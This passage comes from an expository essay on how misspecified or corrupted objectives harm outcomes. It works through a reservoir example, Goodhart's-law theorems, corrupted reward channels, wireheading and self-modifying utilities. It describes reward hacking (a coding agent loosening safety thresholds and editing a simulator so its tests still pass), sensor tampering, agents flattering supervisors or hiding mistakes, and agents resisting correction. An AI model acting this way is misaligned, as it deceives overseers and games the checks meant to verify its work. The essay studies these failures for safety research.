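| Maximises litres pumped | Pumps at full power | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranks plans at random | Any plan, with equal probability | 41.7 | 1.25 | 59.45 |
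| Minimises the true utility | Breaks the dam or does something equally bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two known faults leave the agent at or above the default of 60, as the floor proof requires. The agent with the reversed gauge is always wrong about the water level, yet it scores only 10 points below the default. Because it ranks outcomes correctly, it picks a plan that would be sensible at the other water level, and breaking the dam is not sensible at either level. This protection would disappear if some gauge reading made full pumping the right answer. The 737 MAX had that problem, since pushing the nose down is the right response to a real stall.

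The agent that maximises litres has a working pump and an accurate gauge, but it does worse than any of the damaged agents. In a low reservoir, moderate pumping is worth 90 and full pumping is worth 0. Any rescaled count of litres scores full pumping higher, so it must be wrong by at least 45 points for at least one of these options. The 2ε bound therefore allows a loss of at least 90 points, which is more than the distance from the default to the bottom of the scale, so it does not guarantee that the agent will do as well as the default.

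Damaging this agent's pump would improve the outcome. If the pump broke, the outcome would rise from 0 to 60. If the pump could only run at moderate speed, the agent would run it all the time and achieve 65, which is better than having no agent. The count of litres is therefore a useful objective when the pump is weak but a ruinous one when it is strong. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in a wide range of simulated environments, where optimising an imperfect proxy beyond a critical point often lowered the true reward. The title refers to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

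The random ranking stands for an objective that has nothing to do with what people want. It is equally likely to put any of the three plans first. These are worth 60, 65 and 0 on average, so the expected result is 125/3, or about 41.7. If the agent gains N further plans worth 0, this falls to

125/(N + 3)

which is 1.25 for N = 97. The sensor and actuator rows do not move, because an agent that ranks plans by U never chooses one worth 0 while it can get 60 by doing nothing. New powers are therefore harmless to the agents with the right goal, even the damaged ones, and nearly all of the value is lost if the goal is arbitrary.

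But this result depends on what the new plans do. If each is worth 60, the random ranking yields (125 + 60N)/(N + 3), which is 59.45 for N = 97 and approaches the default as N grows. An arbitrary objective is dangerous if most of the outcomes within the agent's reach are bad, not simply because there are many of them. A chess program with an arbitrary objective, for example, can do little besides lose games. Whether most reachable outcomes are bad depends on the world and on U, and the theorems in the next section give formal conditions for this.

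The average also depends on whether one counts plans or outcomes. An objective that ranks outcomes treats plans with the same result as one option, like the harmless codes at the dam in the first section. The 97 plans worth 60 pull the average towards the default only if they lead to 97 different outcomes that are all as good as leaving the reservoir alone, such as slightly different but equally acceptable water levels. Plans to open 97 gates that have rusted shut would all leave the reservoir unchanged, so they would count as one option.

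### Omitted, unrelated and reversed

The last three rows of the table show different kinds of wrong objective. Maximising litres is a proxy that omits the height of the dam. Designers choose such proxies because they work on ordinary behaviour. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes a city that monitors traffic speed only on highways because monitoring every road would cost too much. An agent that optimises the measured speed pushes congestion onto local streets.

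The same paper distinguishes this omission from two other mistakes. A proxy can include everything people care about but weight it wrongly, or it can measure the right concept in the wrong way. The 2ε bound shows why omissions are often worse than wrong weights. When a weight is slightly off, the error is at most the difference in weight multiplied by the quantity's range. Leaving the quantity out can produce an error as large as its full contribution to U, and the agent can push the quantity to an extreme without lowering its score.

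In the electricity-grid example of Marklund and colleagues, the coding agent's proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the software passes regular simulation tests. Most of the power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Its proxy score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The provider can forbid either change once somebody has thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

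An unrelated objective carries no information about U. Marklund and colleagues' prototype is a reward model, the part of a training system that scores outcomes, that starts from random numbers and never receives human feedback. They call the best expected true utility that an agent can achieve with an unrelated objective the primordial value. Some unrelated objectives can do better than others. Anyone who knows that doing nothing at the reservoir is safe could write an objective that always ranks it first, and would get 60 instead of 41.7. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where no single outcome stands out in advance as safe, so choosing among unrelated objectives gains little. They expect the primordial value to lie far below the contemporary value, which is the best that a policy chosen without any information can achieve.

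A reversed objective is U with its sign flipped. A single misplaced minus sign can produce one, and programmers have made this mistake. According to Marklund and colleagues, the results are typically much worse than with an unrelated objective. At the reservoir, an unrelated objective leads to disaster only if most of the available plans are disastrous, but one such plan is enough for the reversed objective, which is why its row shows 0 in every column. Marklund and colleagues do not rely on this case. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the primordial and the contemporary value, and an agent can cause such an outcome without working against people.

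The amount of information an objective contains about U is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The count of litres contains some information, since moderate pumping is better on average than none. Yet with three plans it leads to 0, while a random ranking leads to 41.7. The reversed objective contains as much information about U as U itself, and an engineer who noticed the minus sign could correct it by deleting one character. Nobody can repair an unrelated objective this way, because they would still have to add everything people want.

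## Theorems on how much value a wrong objective destroys

In the reservoir example, an arbitrary objective destroyed almost no value when the extra plans were worth 60 and nearly all of it when they were worth 0. Two theorems give general conditions for large losses that don't depend on hand-picked plans. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider objectives that omit something people value. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the true utility an objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. Related work on Goodhart's law examines what happens as an agent selects more strongly for a flawed score. In that work, the loss often doesn't push the outcome below the default.

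### Omitting something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* models the state of the world as a list of numbers called attributes. People want more of every attribute, but all of them draw on a limited stock of resources. The agent's objective includes only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. Nothing changes until the agent acts, so the utility of the initial state is the default value, V0.

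The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and U is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. Suppose these two start at 7, and revenue and quality start at 1 (the starting values are invented). This uses all the resources, since 49 + 49 + 1 + 1 = 100, and V0 is 16.

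Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure than community well-being, so the designers use their sum as the proxy. If no attribute can fall below 0, an agent that raises the proxy step by step might pass through these states:

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
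| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first trades are good for people because the constraint uses squares. Raising revenue from 1 takes about 2 units of resources per unit of revenue, while lowering diversity from 7 frees about 14. The advantage disappears once all four attributes reach 5, where U is at its maximum of 20, and every later trade lowers U. U falls below the default only in about the last 1 per cent of the proxy's rise. In the paper's own simulation, true utility also rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly, whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

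The agent ends with diversity and well-being at 0 because no other state is stable. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an included attribute and score higher. The paper's first theorem states the general result that if the agent's optimisation settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

If the proxy contains three of the four attributes, the agent brings each of those to about 5.8 and lowers the fourth to 0, which still leaves U at 17.3, above the default. How much people lose depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. Suppose well-being can become negative, as it might if the system made its users addicted, and each unit below 0 frees one more unit of resources. With a proxy that omits only well-being, U ends at 15.5 if well-being can fall to −2, which is already below the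 default. If well-being can fall to −100, U ends at about −75.5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem u-costly if every way of driving the proxy to the highest value it can reach brings the true utility down to u or lower. (If the proxy approaches that value only intermittently, the true utility need only keep returning to u or lower.) A problem that is u-costly for u = V0 leaves people no better off than they were without the agent, and lower values of u mean larger losses. Their main theorem rests on one condition, which has to hold for every u:

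The set of states that the resources allow and that are worth at least u is compact.

The condition here is that no attribute can increase or decrease forever without the state becoming infeasible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, any proxy that omits an attribute is u-costly for any chosen u, provided that the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. If it fails, at least one incomplete proxy is not guaranteed to be u-costly.

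The proof extends the argument about where the agent stops. Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy value. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum in that state, the agent can lower it slightly and raise an included one. This increases the proxy value, so the new state must be worth less than u. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore ends in a state worth less than u, whichever route it takes.

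The condition fails if the agent can convert attributes into each other at a constant rate. For example, if the limit were that the attributes sum to at most 16, rather than that their squares sum to at most 100, every trade would leave U at 16, and the agent could lower well-being forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition that rules such cases out. Apart from some technical requirements, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute must decrease toward zero as that attribute increases. Most things people value plausibly have diminishing returns of this kind.

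Other assumptions are more restrictive. Lowering any attribute has to free resources that the agent can use, which is true of users' attention but not of the water level in a lake that the recommender never affects. Many quantities also have a natural minimum, which limits how much people can lose. The proxy must keep increasing with each attribute it includes, so the theorem does not cover a pharmacy robot whose task is to fill 200 trays and stop. Finally, the agent has to reach the proxy's maximum. In the table above, an agent that stopped at 98 per cent of that maximum would have left people slightly better off than before.

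### How many bits a safe objective needs

Designers who cannot list everything they value might convey it in some other way, such as through many human judgements. Marklund and colleagues cover all such methods by considering only the mutual information between U and the objective Û, which is the number of bits by which knowing Û reduces the uncertainty about U. A fixed-length message conveying the designers' wishes needs at least that many bits, and a recorded choice between two options supplies at most one bit.

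In their model, each outcome has a true utility between −1 and 1. The designers choose Û before anyone knows which outcomes the environment allows. The agent then learns everything about the environment and follows the policy with the highest expected Û.

The primordial value, P, is the best expected true utility this agent can achieve with an unrelated objective, and σ is the standard deviation of the true utility in that case. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below the safety threshold, T, which can be anywhere from P + σ/2 to the contemporary value. If T equals the contemporary value, any result worse than an ignorant agent could achieve is a catastrophe.

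The theorem also needs the attainability of an outcome. This is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring the outcome about, averaged over all the environments that might turn out to be the real one. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent's expected true utility is at least T, then

I(U; Û) ≥ (1/a) × D(T ‖ P + σ/2)

where I is the mutual information and

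D(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q.

For a threshold of 0.5, a primordial term P + σ/2 of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million,

D = 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33

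and the objective must contain at least 2.33 million bits about U.

Marklund and colleagues work through a special case that explains both factors. In it, 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, and each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million. This can be pictured as sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will bring about the highest-scoring outcome in that group. If its objective contains no information about U, the top outcome is safe in 1 per cent of the groups. For the top outcome to be safe in half the groups, the objective needs some information about each group, and these amounts add up because the outcomes in one group give no information about those in another.

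D is the number of bits needed per group. Identifying one outcome in a hundred takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, so doing this for half the groups takes an average of about 3.3 bits per group. The designers save one bit per group because it does not matter which half they get right. The factor 1/a is the number of groups. Marklund and colleagues compare it to the length of a contingency plan, because designers have to list many safe outcomes before they can expect one to be attainable.

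The size of the bound depends mostly on attainability. If the primordial term falls from 0.01 to one in a million, D rises only from 2.3 bits to 9.0, because it grows logarithmically as the term shrinks. The same ten-thousand-fold drop in attainability makes the bound ten thousand times larger. The 2.33 million bits in the example are not much of an obstacle, since they take up about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs, and a large company could collect that many human choices. With an attainability of one in 10¹⁵, the same formula gives about 290 terabytes.

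Marklund and colleagues expect numbers of the second kind for the coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. An outcome here is the whole future record of prompts, incoming data and logs, and they estimate that specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the contingency plan would have to list millions or billions of them, which no provider could do.

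This estimate probably overstates D. The bound counts the bits needed to find some safe record, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to write one out in full. The two numbers are close only if safe records are extremely rare among all possible records. They may well be, since most possible records are gibberish. But then a short rule against gibberish would convey something about nearly all possible records, and the theorem assumes that no such rule exists.

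An objective can also satisfy the bound and still be disastrous. The reversed objective contains as much information about U as any objective can, but Marklund and colleagues expect it to lead to a value far below the primordial value.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The theorem treats the true utilities of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about another that is almost identical. But with real preferences, anyone who knows that a two-hour blackout is bad can infer that a three-hour blackout is bad too. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same true utility, and only the utilities of different clusters are independent. The formula stays the same, except that a now stands for the attainability of the most attainable cluster.

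How much clustering helps depends on whether the outcomes in a cluster are attainable together. Marklund and colleagues focus on the case where either all of them are attainable or none are, and clustering changes nothing in that case. At the opposite extreme, a cluster might contain a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent then has about a 63 per cent chance of being able to bring about at least one of them, and the bound drops from 2.33 million bits to 3.7 bits.

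Some real clusters look more like the second case. The cluster "the grid runs about as well as it does now" contains a vast number of records, and the coding agent can almost always bring about one of them by doing nothing. But the theorem assumes the clusters are known. A real objective has to distinguish records of a healthy grid from records that look healthy because the agent has altered the simulator, and nobody knows how many bits that takes.

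In this model, the designers cannot give doing nothing the highest score, because the objective scores only outcomes, and doing nothing leads to different outcomes in different environments. Marklund and colleagues call objectives that score only outcomes consequentialist. Their theorem does not apply to objectives that score actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people.

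Almost all of this information is needed only because the objective must be fixed in advance. Once the designers know which of the million groups is attainable, they need just 2.33 bits about that group instead of 2.33 million bits. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the objective while the agent works. The designers can comment on the agent's behavior, and the agent can ask about outcomes whose value is uncertain and learn from its surroundings what people want. All of this requires an agent that lets people correct it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* sets the same condition for its proposal to revise a proxy at regular intervals.

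Both theorems also assume an agent that maximises its objective exactly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training never produces one, because a network of limited size cannot represent every possible policy, limited data give an imperfect picture of the world, and training stops before it finds the best available solution. The paper argues that these training errors add to the errors in the objective, so the finished model departs from its designers' intentions in ways that nobody has specified. However, a weaker search also finds fewer of the outcomes that a proxy overrates, which could reduce the harm. Both effects are possible, and neither theorem shows which is larger.

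A model may not optimise anything once it is in use. Developers often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early and then deploy it with frozen parameters, so it no longer changes in response to reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. Their theorem is relevant to a frozen model that plans towards outcomes as if it were maximising an objective, but not to one that repeats habits that scored well in training.

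### When over-optimising a proxy is harmless

Exact maximisation is the end of a gradual process, and an agent may stop well before it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens along the way. They write the proxy as

Û = U + ξ

where ξ is an error, which in most of their cases is independent of U. Options come at random from some distribution, and stronger optimisation means discarding all options except those with a higher and higher Û. The true utility of the remaining options depends mainly on the tail of the error distribution, that is, on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

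An invented example shows the difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. True utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random option is worth 0.5 on average. The average error is 0.1 for both kinds. The chance of an error above x is e^(−10x) for the light-tailed error and 1/(1 + 10x)² for the heavy-tailed one.

| Options kept | Average true utility, light tail | Average true utility, heavy tail |
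|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Û of at least 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Û of at least 2 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Û of at least 11 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

To reach a score of 11, an option worth 1 needs an error of 10 and an option worth 0 needs an error of 11. With the light tail, the larger error is about 22,000 times rarer, so nearly all the options that reach that score are worth 1. With the heavy tail, it is only 1.2 times rarer, so the score is almost no guide to true utility.

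El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the pattern weak Goodhart when further optimisation becomes useless, as with light tails, and strong Goodhart when it becomes harmful, as with heavy tails. The result is milder than both if U and the error are normally distributed. The correlation between Û and U among the selected options then tends to zero, but extremely slowly, and the average true utility keeps rising.

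A proxy with heavy-tailed errors has to be very accurate to remain useful under strong selection. The results of El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if Û and U have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the best half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the best 14 per cent. Selecting the best 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, an agent that picks the best of a million plans would need a correlation within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1.

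But "harmful" here means worse than stopping earlier. As long as the error is independent of U, no amount of selection can push the average U below that of a random option, because a better option needs a smaller error to reach any given score and so is at least as likely to reach it as a worse one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavier tail than U, the average goes back to exactly the level of a random option. The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour is usually proportional to the KL divergence between the new and the original model. The paper shows that this penalty gives little protection if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail.

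Suppose that the original model writes a certain worthless answer once in a billion times and that the reward model mistakenly gives this answer a score of a million. A new model that writes it once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, scores about 1,000 points higher on average. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.013, measured with natural logarithms, so the penalty is tiny. The new model is almost exactly as useful to people as the original. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed, independent errors, relaxing the penalty raises the true utility without limit if the true utility has no upper bound.

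Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Across tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one of the tests was ambiguous. They also used a search algorithm to find texts with unusually high scores. A language model that wrote the best of these once in a hundred times would have raised its average score by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of more than 13. This is some evidence that such reward models lack extreme errors that a language model could exploit at a low KL divergence. It is weaker evidence about the much larger systems that developers use today. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of the true utility.

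If the error is not independent of U, expected true utility can fall below the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of U, but extreme errors are most common among the worst options. As selection becomes stricter, expected true utility falls without limit. Something similar may happen when an agent can tamper with its own measurements, if the plans that inflate the score most are also the most destructive.

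The recommender system's errors are also dependent, but for a different reason. The agent raises the proxy by taking resources away from diversity and well-being. Kwa and colleagues mention that extreme optimisation could lower the true utility in this way. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis of tails to errors that depend on the goal. In the paper's benign case, optimisation remains useful. According to Maier and colleagues, the results so far suggest that this happens when the true utility has a heavier tail than the error.

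Maier and colleagues believe that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences have many dimensions that a proxy leaves unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. They say nobody can measure the tail of the error in advance without a mathematical description of U, or therefore find the point where optimisation becomes harmful. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation as a matter of principle.

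Being unable to measure the tail is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues found weak evidence of light tails in the reward models they tested. Developers may also notice the turning point as they pass it, if they can still judge results directly and undo the damage. That would not work for the systems Maier and colleagues worry about, which have learnt to resist correction.

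### Worse than the default, or only worse than the best

These results use different points of comparison, and a loss in one of them can be a gain in another.

| Result | Point of comparison | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted attributes | The initial state, which is the default | The outcome can fall below it by any amount, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough |
| Information bound | A safety threshold no higher than the contemporary value | The average outcome falls below it if the objective contains too little information |
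| Light-tailed, independent errors | An earlier stage of optimisation | Further optimisation adds nothing, or still helps |
| Heavy-tailed, independent errors | An earlier stage of optimisation | The outcome gets worse, but never worse than a random option |
| Errors concentrated among the worst options | A random option | The outcome can fall below it without limit |
| Errors of at most ε (previous section) | The best policy | The outcome is at most 2ε worse |

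Only the omission theorem uses the default itself as the starting point. The information bound comes close if the designers set the threshold at the contemporary value, which is at least as high as the average result of doing nothing. *Correlated Proxies* also uses a baseline similar to the default, since it defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy achieves. The definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, which excludes a reversed objective.

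The results on independent errors can be used to compare an agent with having no agent only if a random option is about as good as having none. This is roughly true for a language model whose options are the answers it would have written anyway, but it can be badly wrong for an agent that chooses among all the actions available to it.

In the example of the dam with 1,000 codes, an agent whose score has become pure noise is nearly harmless if the noise applies to codes, but ruinous if it applies to outcomes and the agent knows how to bring about whichever outcome scores highest.

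## How a utility becomes corrupted

The theorems in the previous section assume the agent already has the wrong objective. An agent can acquire one through a broken reward sensor, an error in a stored number, misleading training data, changes it makes to itself, or people whose judgement it has influenced. Each of these can corrupt the objective without damaging the agent's search.

### A broken reward sensor

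*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al.) describes a hypothetical house robot that learns from rewards. The robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. Its wheels, camera, model and search all work as before. Only the reward it receives in the shower has changed, and because its search is competent, the robot goes there and stays.

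Everitt and colleagues describe such cases with a corrupt reward Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, with rewards between 0 and 1, plus a corruption function, C. If the true reward in state s is Ṙ(s), the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C leaves the reward unchanged in the kitchen but turns every reward into 1 in the shower. The agent's regret is how much more true reward it could have collected if it had known everything about its environment.

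In one experiment, an agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles. Most tiles are worth 0.1, up to four goal tiles are worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0. After a million steps, an agent trained by Q-learning had observed an average reward of about 0.92, but its true average was between 0.009 and 0.03. An agent that stood still on an ordinary tile would have done better, averaging 0.1.

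### What an agent can learn from corrupt rewards

The robot cannot discover the fault from its rewards alone. Suppose it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. In one possible world, the kitchen reward is right and the shower is really worth 0. In a mirrored world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, so the shower is worth 1 and the kitchen 0.4, and a different corruption function produces the same observations. Because the robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, it must behave the same way in both. Always showering loses 0.6 per step in the first world, and always cooking loses the same amount in the second. The best it can do is toss a coin at each step, which loses 0.3 per step on average in either world.

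Everitt and colleagues use this mirroring to prove that no agent can avoid the problem without assumptions. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Doing nothing does not help, because every policy averages 0.5 per step across a pair of mirrored worlds. Designers usually know more than this, for instance that the house was tolerable before the robot arrived, which rules out many of the mirrored worlds.

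An agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward can do no better than one that treats the observed reward as its goal. Everitt and colleagues show that this can happen even in an easy environment, where the agent can go anywhere and stay there, most places are fairly good, and only a few rewards are corrupt. Suppose that ten rooms show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and that at most two of them are wrong. All ten may be right, or the room that shows 1.0 may be worth 0.1 and the room that shows 0.1 may be worth 1.0. An agent that thinks the first possibility more likely will settle in the room that shows 1.0, whether it wants the observed reward or the true one. If those two rewards are in fact swapped, it gets 0.9 less per step than it could, forever, because nothing it observes in that room will change its mind.

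This is a worst-case result. If honest sensors are much more common than swapped ones, the agent's choice is a sensible bet. Regret measures the loss against the best policy, so an agent with high regret may be useless rather than harmful. But the agent's search favours overrated rooms. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward is always within ε of the true one, which would restore the 2ε bound. They rejected the assumption because all their examples violate it.

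Cross-checked data can solve the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so the robot has no other observation to check against the false reward it gets in the shower. It would have one if it could ask a person in the kitchen what showering is worth. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can work out a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be sound or from more than 2q states. For q = 1, observing the shower's reward from three rooms is enough, since at least two of the observations must be correct and will match. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with such data for every state learns all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and that its average regret then approaches zero.

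The proof needs an environment without traps, because the agent has to visit every state. It also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information, as when a sensor gets wet in certain places. If everyone the agent asks has the same mistaken opinion, the vote will give the wrong answer.

Watching people is a weaker check than asking them. Suppose that a person keeps trying to leave a room and succeeds half the time, but a sensor fault makes the robot see every attempt as an effort to stay. To the robot, the person seems to want to stay and to fail half the time. Both explanations predict the same movements. If the robot considers sensor faults rare, it concludes that the person likes the room, and it stays there itself. Everitt and colleagues have more confidence in combining several kinds of evidence and in occasional careful evaluations, which a robot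 can receive in a laboratory where its sensors are known to work.

### Errors in a stored objective

Everitt and colleagues mention a second explanation for the robot in the shower. The water might trigger a buffer overflow, a software error in which data spill into memory reserved for something else. Such errors can also change an objective that the designers wrote correctly.

The pharmacy robot scores 1 for a correct tray and −10 for a wrong one. Computers often store such a number in 32 bits, and a failing memory chip can flip one of them. If it flips the lowest bit of the −10, the penalty changes by about 0.000001. If it flips the sign bit, a wrong tray scores 10, and the robot uses its working camera to pick out the wrong vials.

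A flip of the highest bit of the exponent, which sets the number's size, is harder to notice. It shrinks the penalty for a wrong tray almost to zero. The robot still fills every tray correctly, because a correct tray scores 1 and a wrong one scores about 0, so it passes every ordinary test and hurts no one while its camera works. If the camera then breaks, half the trays it fills will be wrong. An intact robot that detected this would stop before hurting anyone, but the corrupted one calculates an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 per tray and continues. (The figures are invented.)

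The example also shows that the size of a fault is a poor guide to the harm it causes. All three errors change one bit, and the search works equally well after each. A programmer's typo can have the same effects, but it is present from the first day and in every copy of the robot.

### Learned objectives that generalise wrongly

An agent that learns its objective from examples can end up with a corrupted one even if no component fails. Suppose the pharmacy trains its robot on 10,000 trays, and the prescribed vial is always at the front of its shelf during training. "Take the prescribed drug" and "take the vial at the front" then receive the same score on every tray. Which one the robot learns depends on which its learning algorithm picks up more easily. If it learns the second, its objective is wrong from the start, but the mistake has no effect until somebody rearranges the shelves.

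The new arrangement doesn't affect the robot's skills. The robot can still find its way around the room, grip vials and plan a route, so it delivers the wrong drugs efficiently. If its skills had also depended on the old arrangement, it would have dropped vials or stopped, and the pharmacists would have taken over. This kind of corruption is dangerous when an agent's competence carries over to new situations better than its objective does.

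More data of the same kind would not have helped. A single tray with the prescribed vial at the back would have distinguished the two objectives, but the designers would have had to think of including it.

### Agents that rewrite their own utility

An agent that can access its own code might change its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program rewarded for winning. The program communicates through a text interface, and a bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

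Whether the program uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges future events by whatever utility it will have at the time. An ignorant agent judges them by its present utility but does not realise that a rewritten version of itself would act differently. A realistic agent also uses its present utility but predicts correctly how the rewritten version would act. Suppose that the program wins nine games in ten with its original utility, and that after the change it no longer tries and loses every game. (The figures are invented.) The three agents then value their options as follows:

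| Agent | Keep the utility | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ignorant | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Realistic | 0.9 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility on purpose. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it may replace its utility by accident, as a robot might damage its own circuits because its model does not include them. The realistic agent keeps its utility. In the first two cases, the agent's search still works when the agent picks the command that replaces its utility. Afterwards, every outcome scores 1, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

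An agent could also give itself a different utility under which outcomes still matter, and it would then use its search to pursue that utility instead. An ignorant agent has no reason to avoid this either.

### Feedback from people the agent can influence

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert venue. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to visitors who are old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for every drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot can tell who is an adult from their appearance with two-thirds accuracy. Staff check the age of 1 per cent of visitors, correct any mistake and deduct a point from the robot for it.

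The wristband is meant to record a fact about the visitor, but the robot produces that record itself. It earns about 0.50 points per visitor if it hands out wristbands by appearance and 0.99 if it gives one to everybody. Sorting by appearance would earn more points only if staff checked more than three-quarters of all visitors.

A supervisor's approval has the same weakness. The agent can earn it by doing good work or by hiding its mistakes and flattering the supervisor. In the second case, approval no longer tracks the true utility, but the agent's search still works and may find the most effective flattery. It is hard to say exactly where manipulation begins, because honest advice also changes what people ask for.

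An agent that tries to learn what people want can also have a reason to distort its feedback. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess agent that is unsure which utility function is true. It gives a probability of 2/3 to a function that assigns −1 to losing, and 1/3 to one that assigns 1 to losing. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. Under the agent's current beliefs, the expected utility of losing is −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so it should avoid losing. But suppose it can lose and also alter its sensor to show a reward of 1. It would then become certain that the second function is true, and losing has the maximum utility under that function. If the agent judges plans by what it will believe afterwards, it prefers to lose and alter the sensor.

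Everitt and Hutter suggest restricting the agent to actions that do not shift its beliefs about the true utility in a predictable direction. For example, deciding to look in a fridge should not change the agent's belief about whether there is milk in it, though what it sees there can. An agent that expects its evidence to favour the easier goal, whatever the truth is, must be tampering with the evidence. They prove that an agent under this restriction gains nothing from altering its reward, but the proof covers only an agent that takes a single action and whose designers have given it beliefs about utilities that match the rewards it expects from undamaged sensors.

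### When a false belief and a wrong utility look the same

The classification of these accidents is partly a matter of description, because some errors in an agent's beliefs have exactly the same effect as a change in its utility. Let P(o | a) be the true probability of outcome o after action a, and P̂(o | a) the probability in the agent's model. If the agent has the right utility but the wrong model, it assigns action a the value

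Σ P̂(o | a) U(o) = Σ P(o | a) × [U(o) P̂(o | a)/P(o | a)]

where both sums run over all outcomes. The right-hand side is the value that an agent with the correct model would assign to a if the expression in square brackets were its utility. The two agents therefore choose the same actions. The identity holds wherever the ratio is defined, which means that the false model must not give a positive probability to anything impossible.

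Suppose that the pharmacy robot's camera has failed without its noticing. It believes that 99 per cent of its trays are correct, when in fact half are. It values filling a tray at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 and keeps working. Now take a robot that knows half its trays are wrong but scores a correct one as

1 × 0.99/0.5 = 1.98

and a wrong one as

−10 × 0.01/0.5 = −0.2

This robot also values filling a tray at 0.5 × 1.98 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.89. It gives its mistakes little weight, while the other robot doesn't recognize its own, but both fill the same trays, and the true value of filling one is −4.5 in both cases. The commands that MCAS sent on the 737 MAX can also be described in either way.

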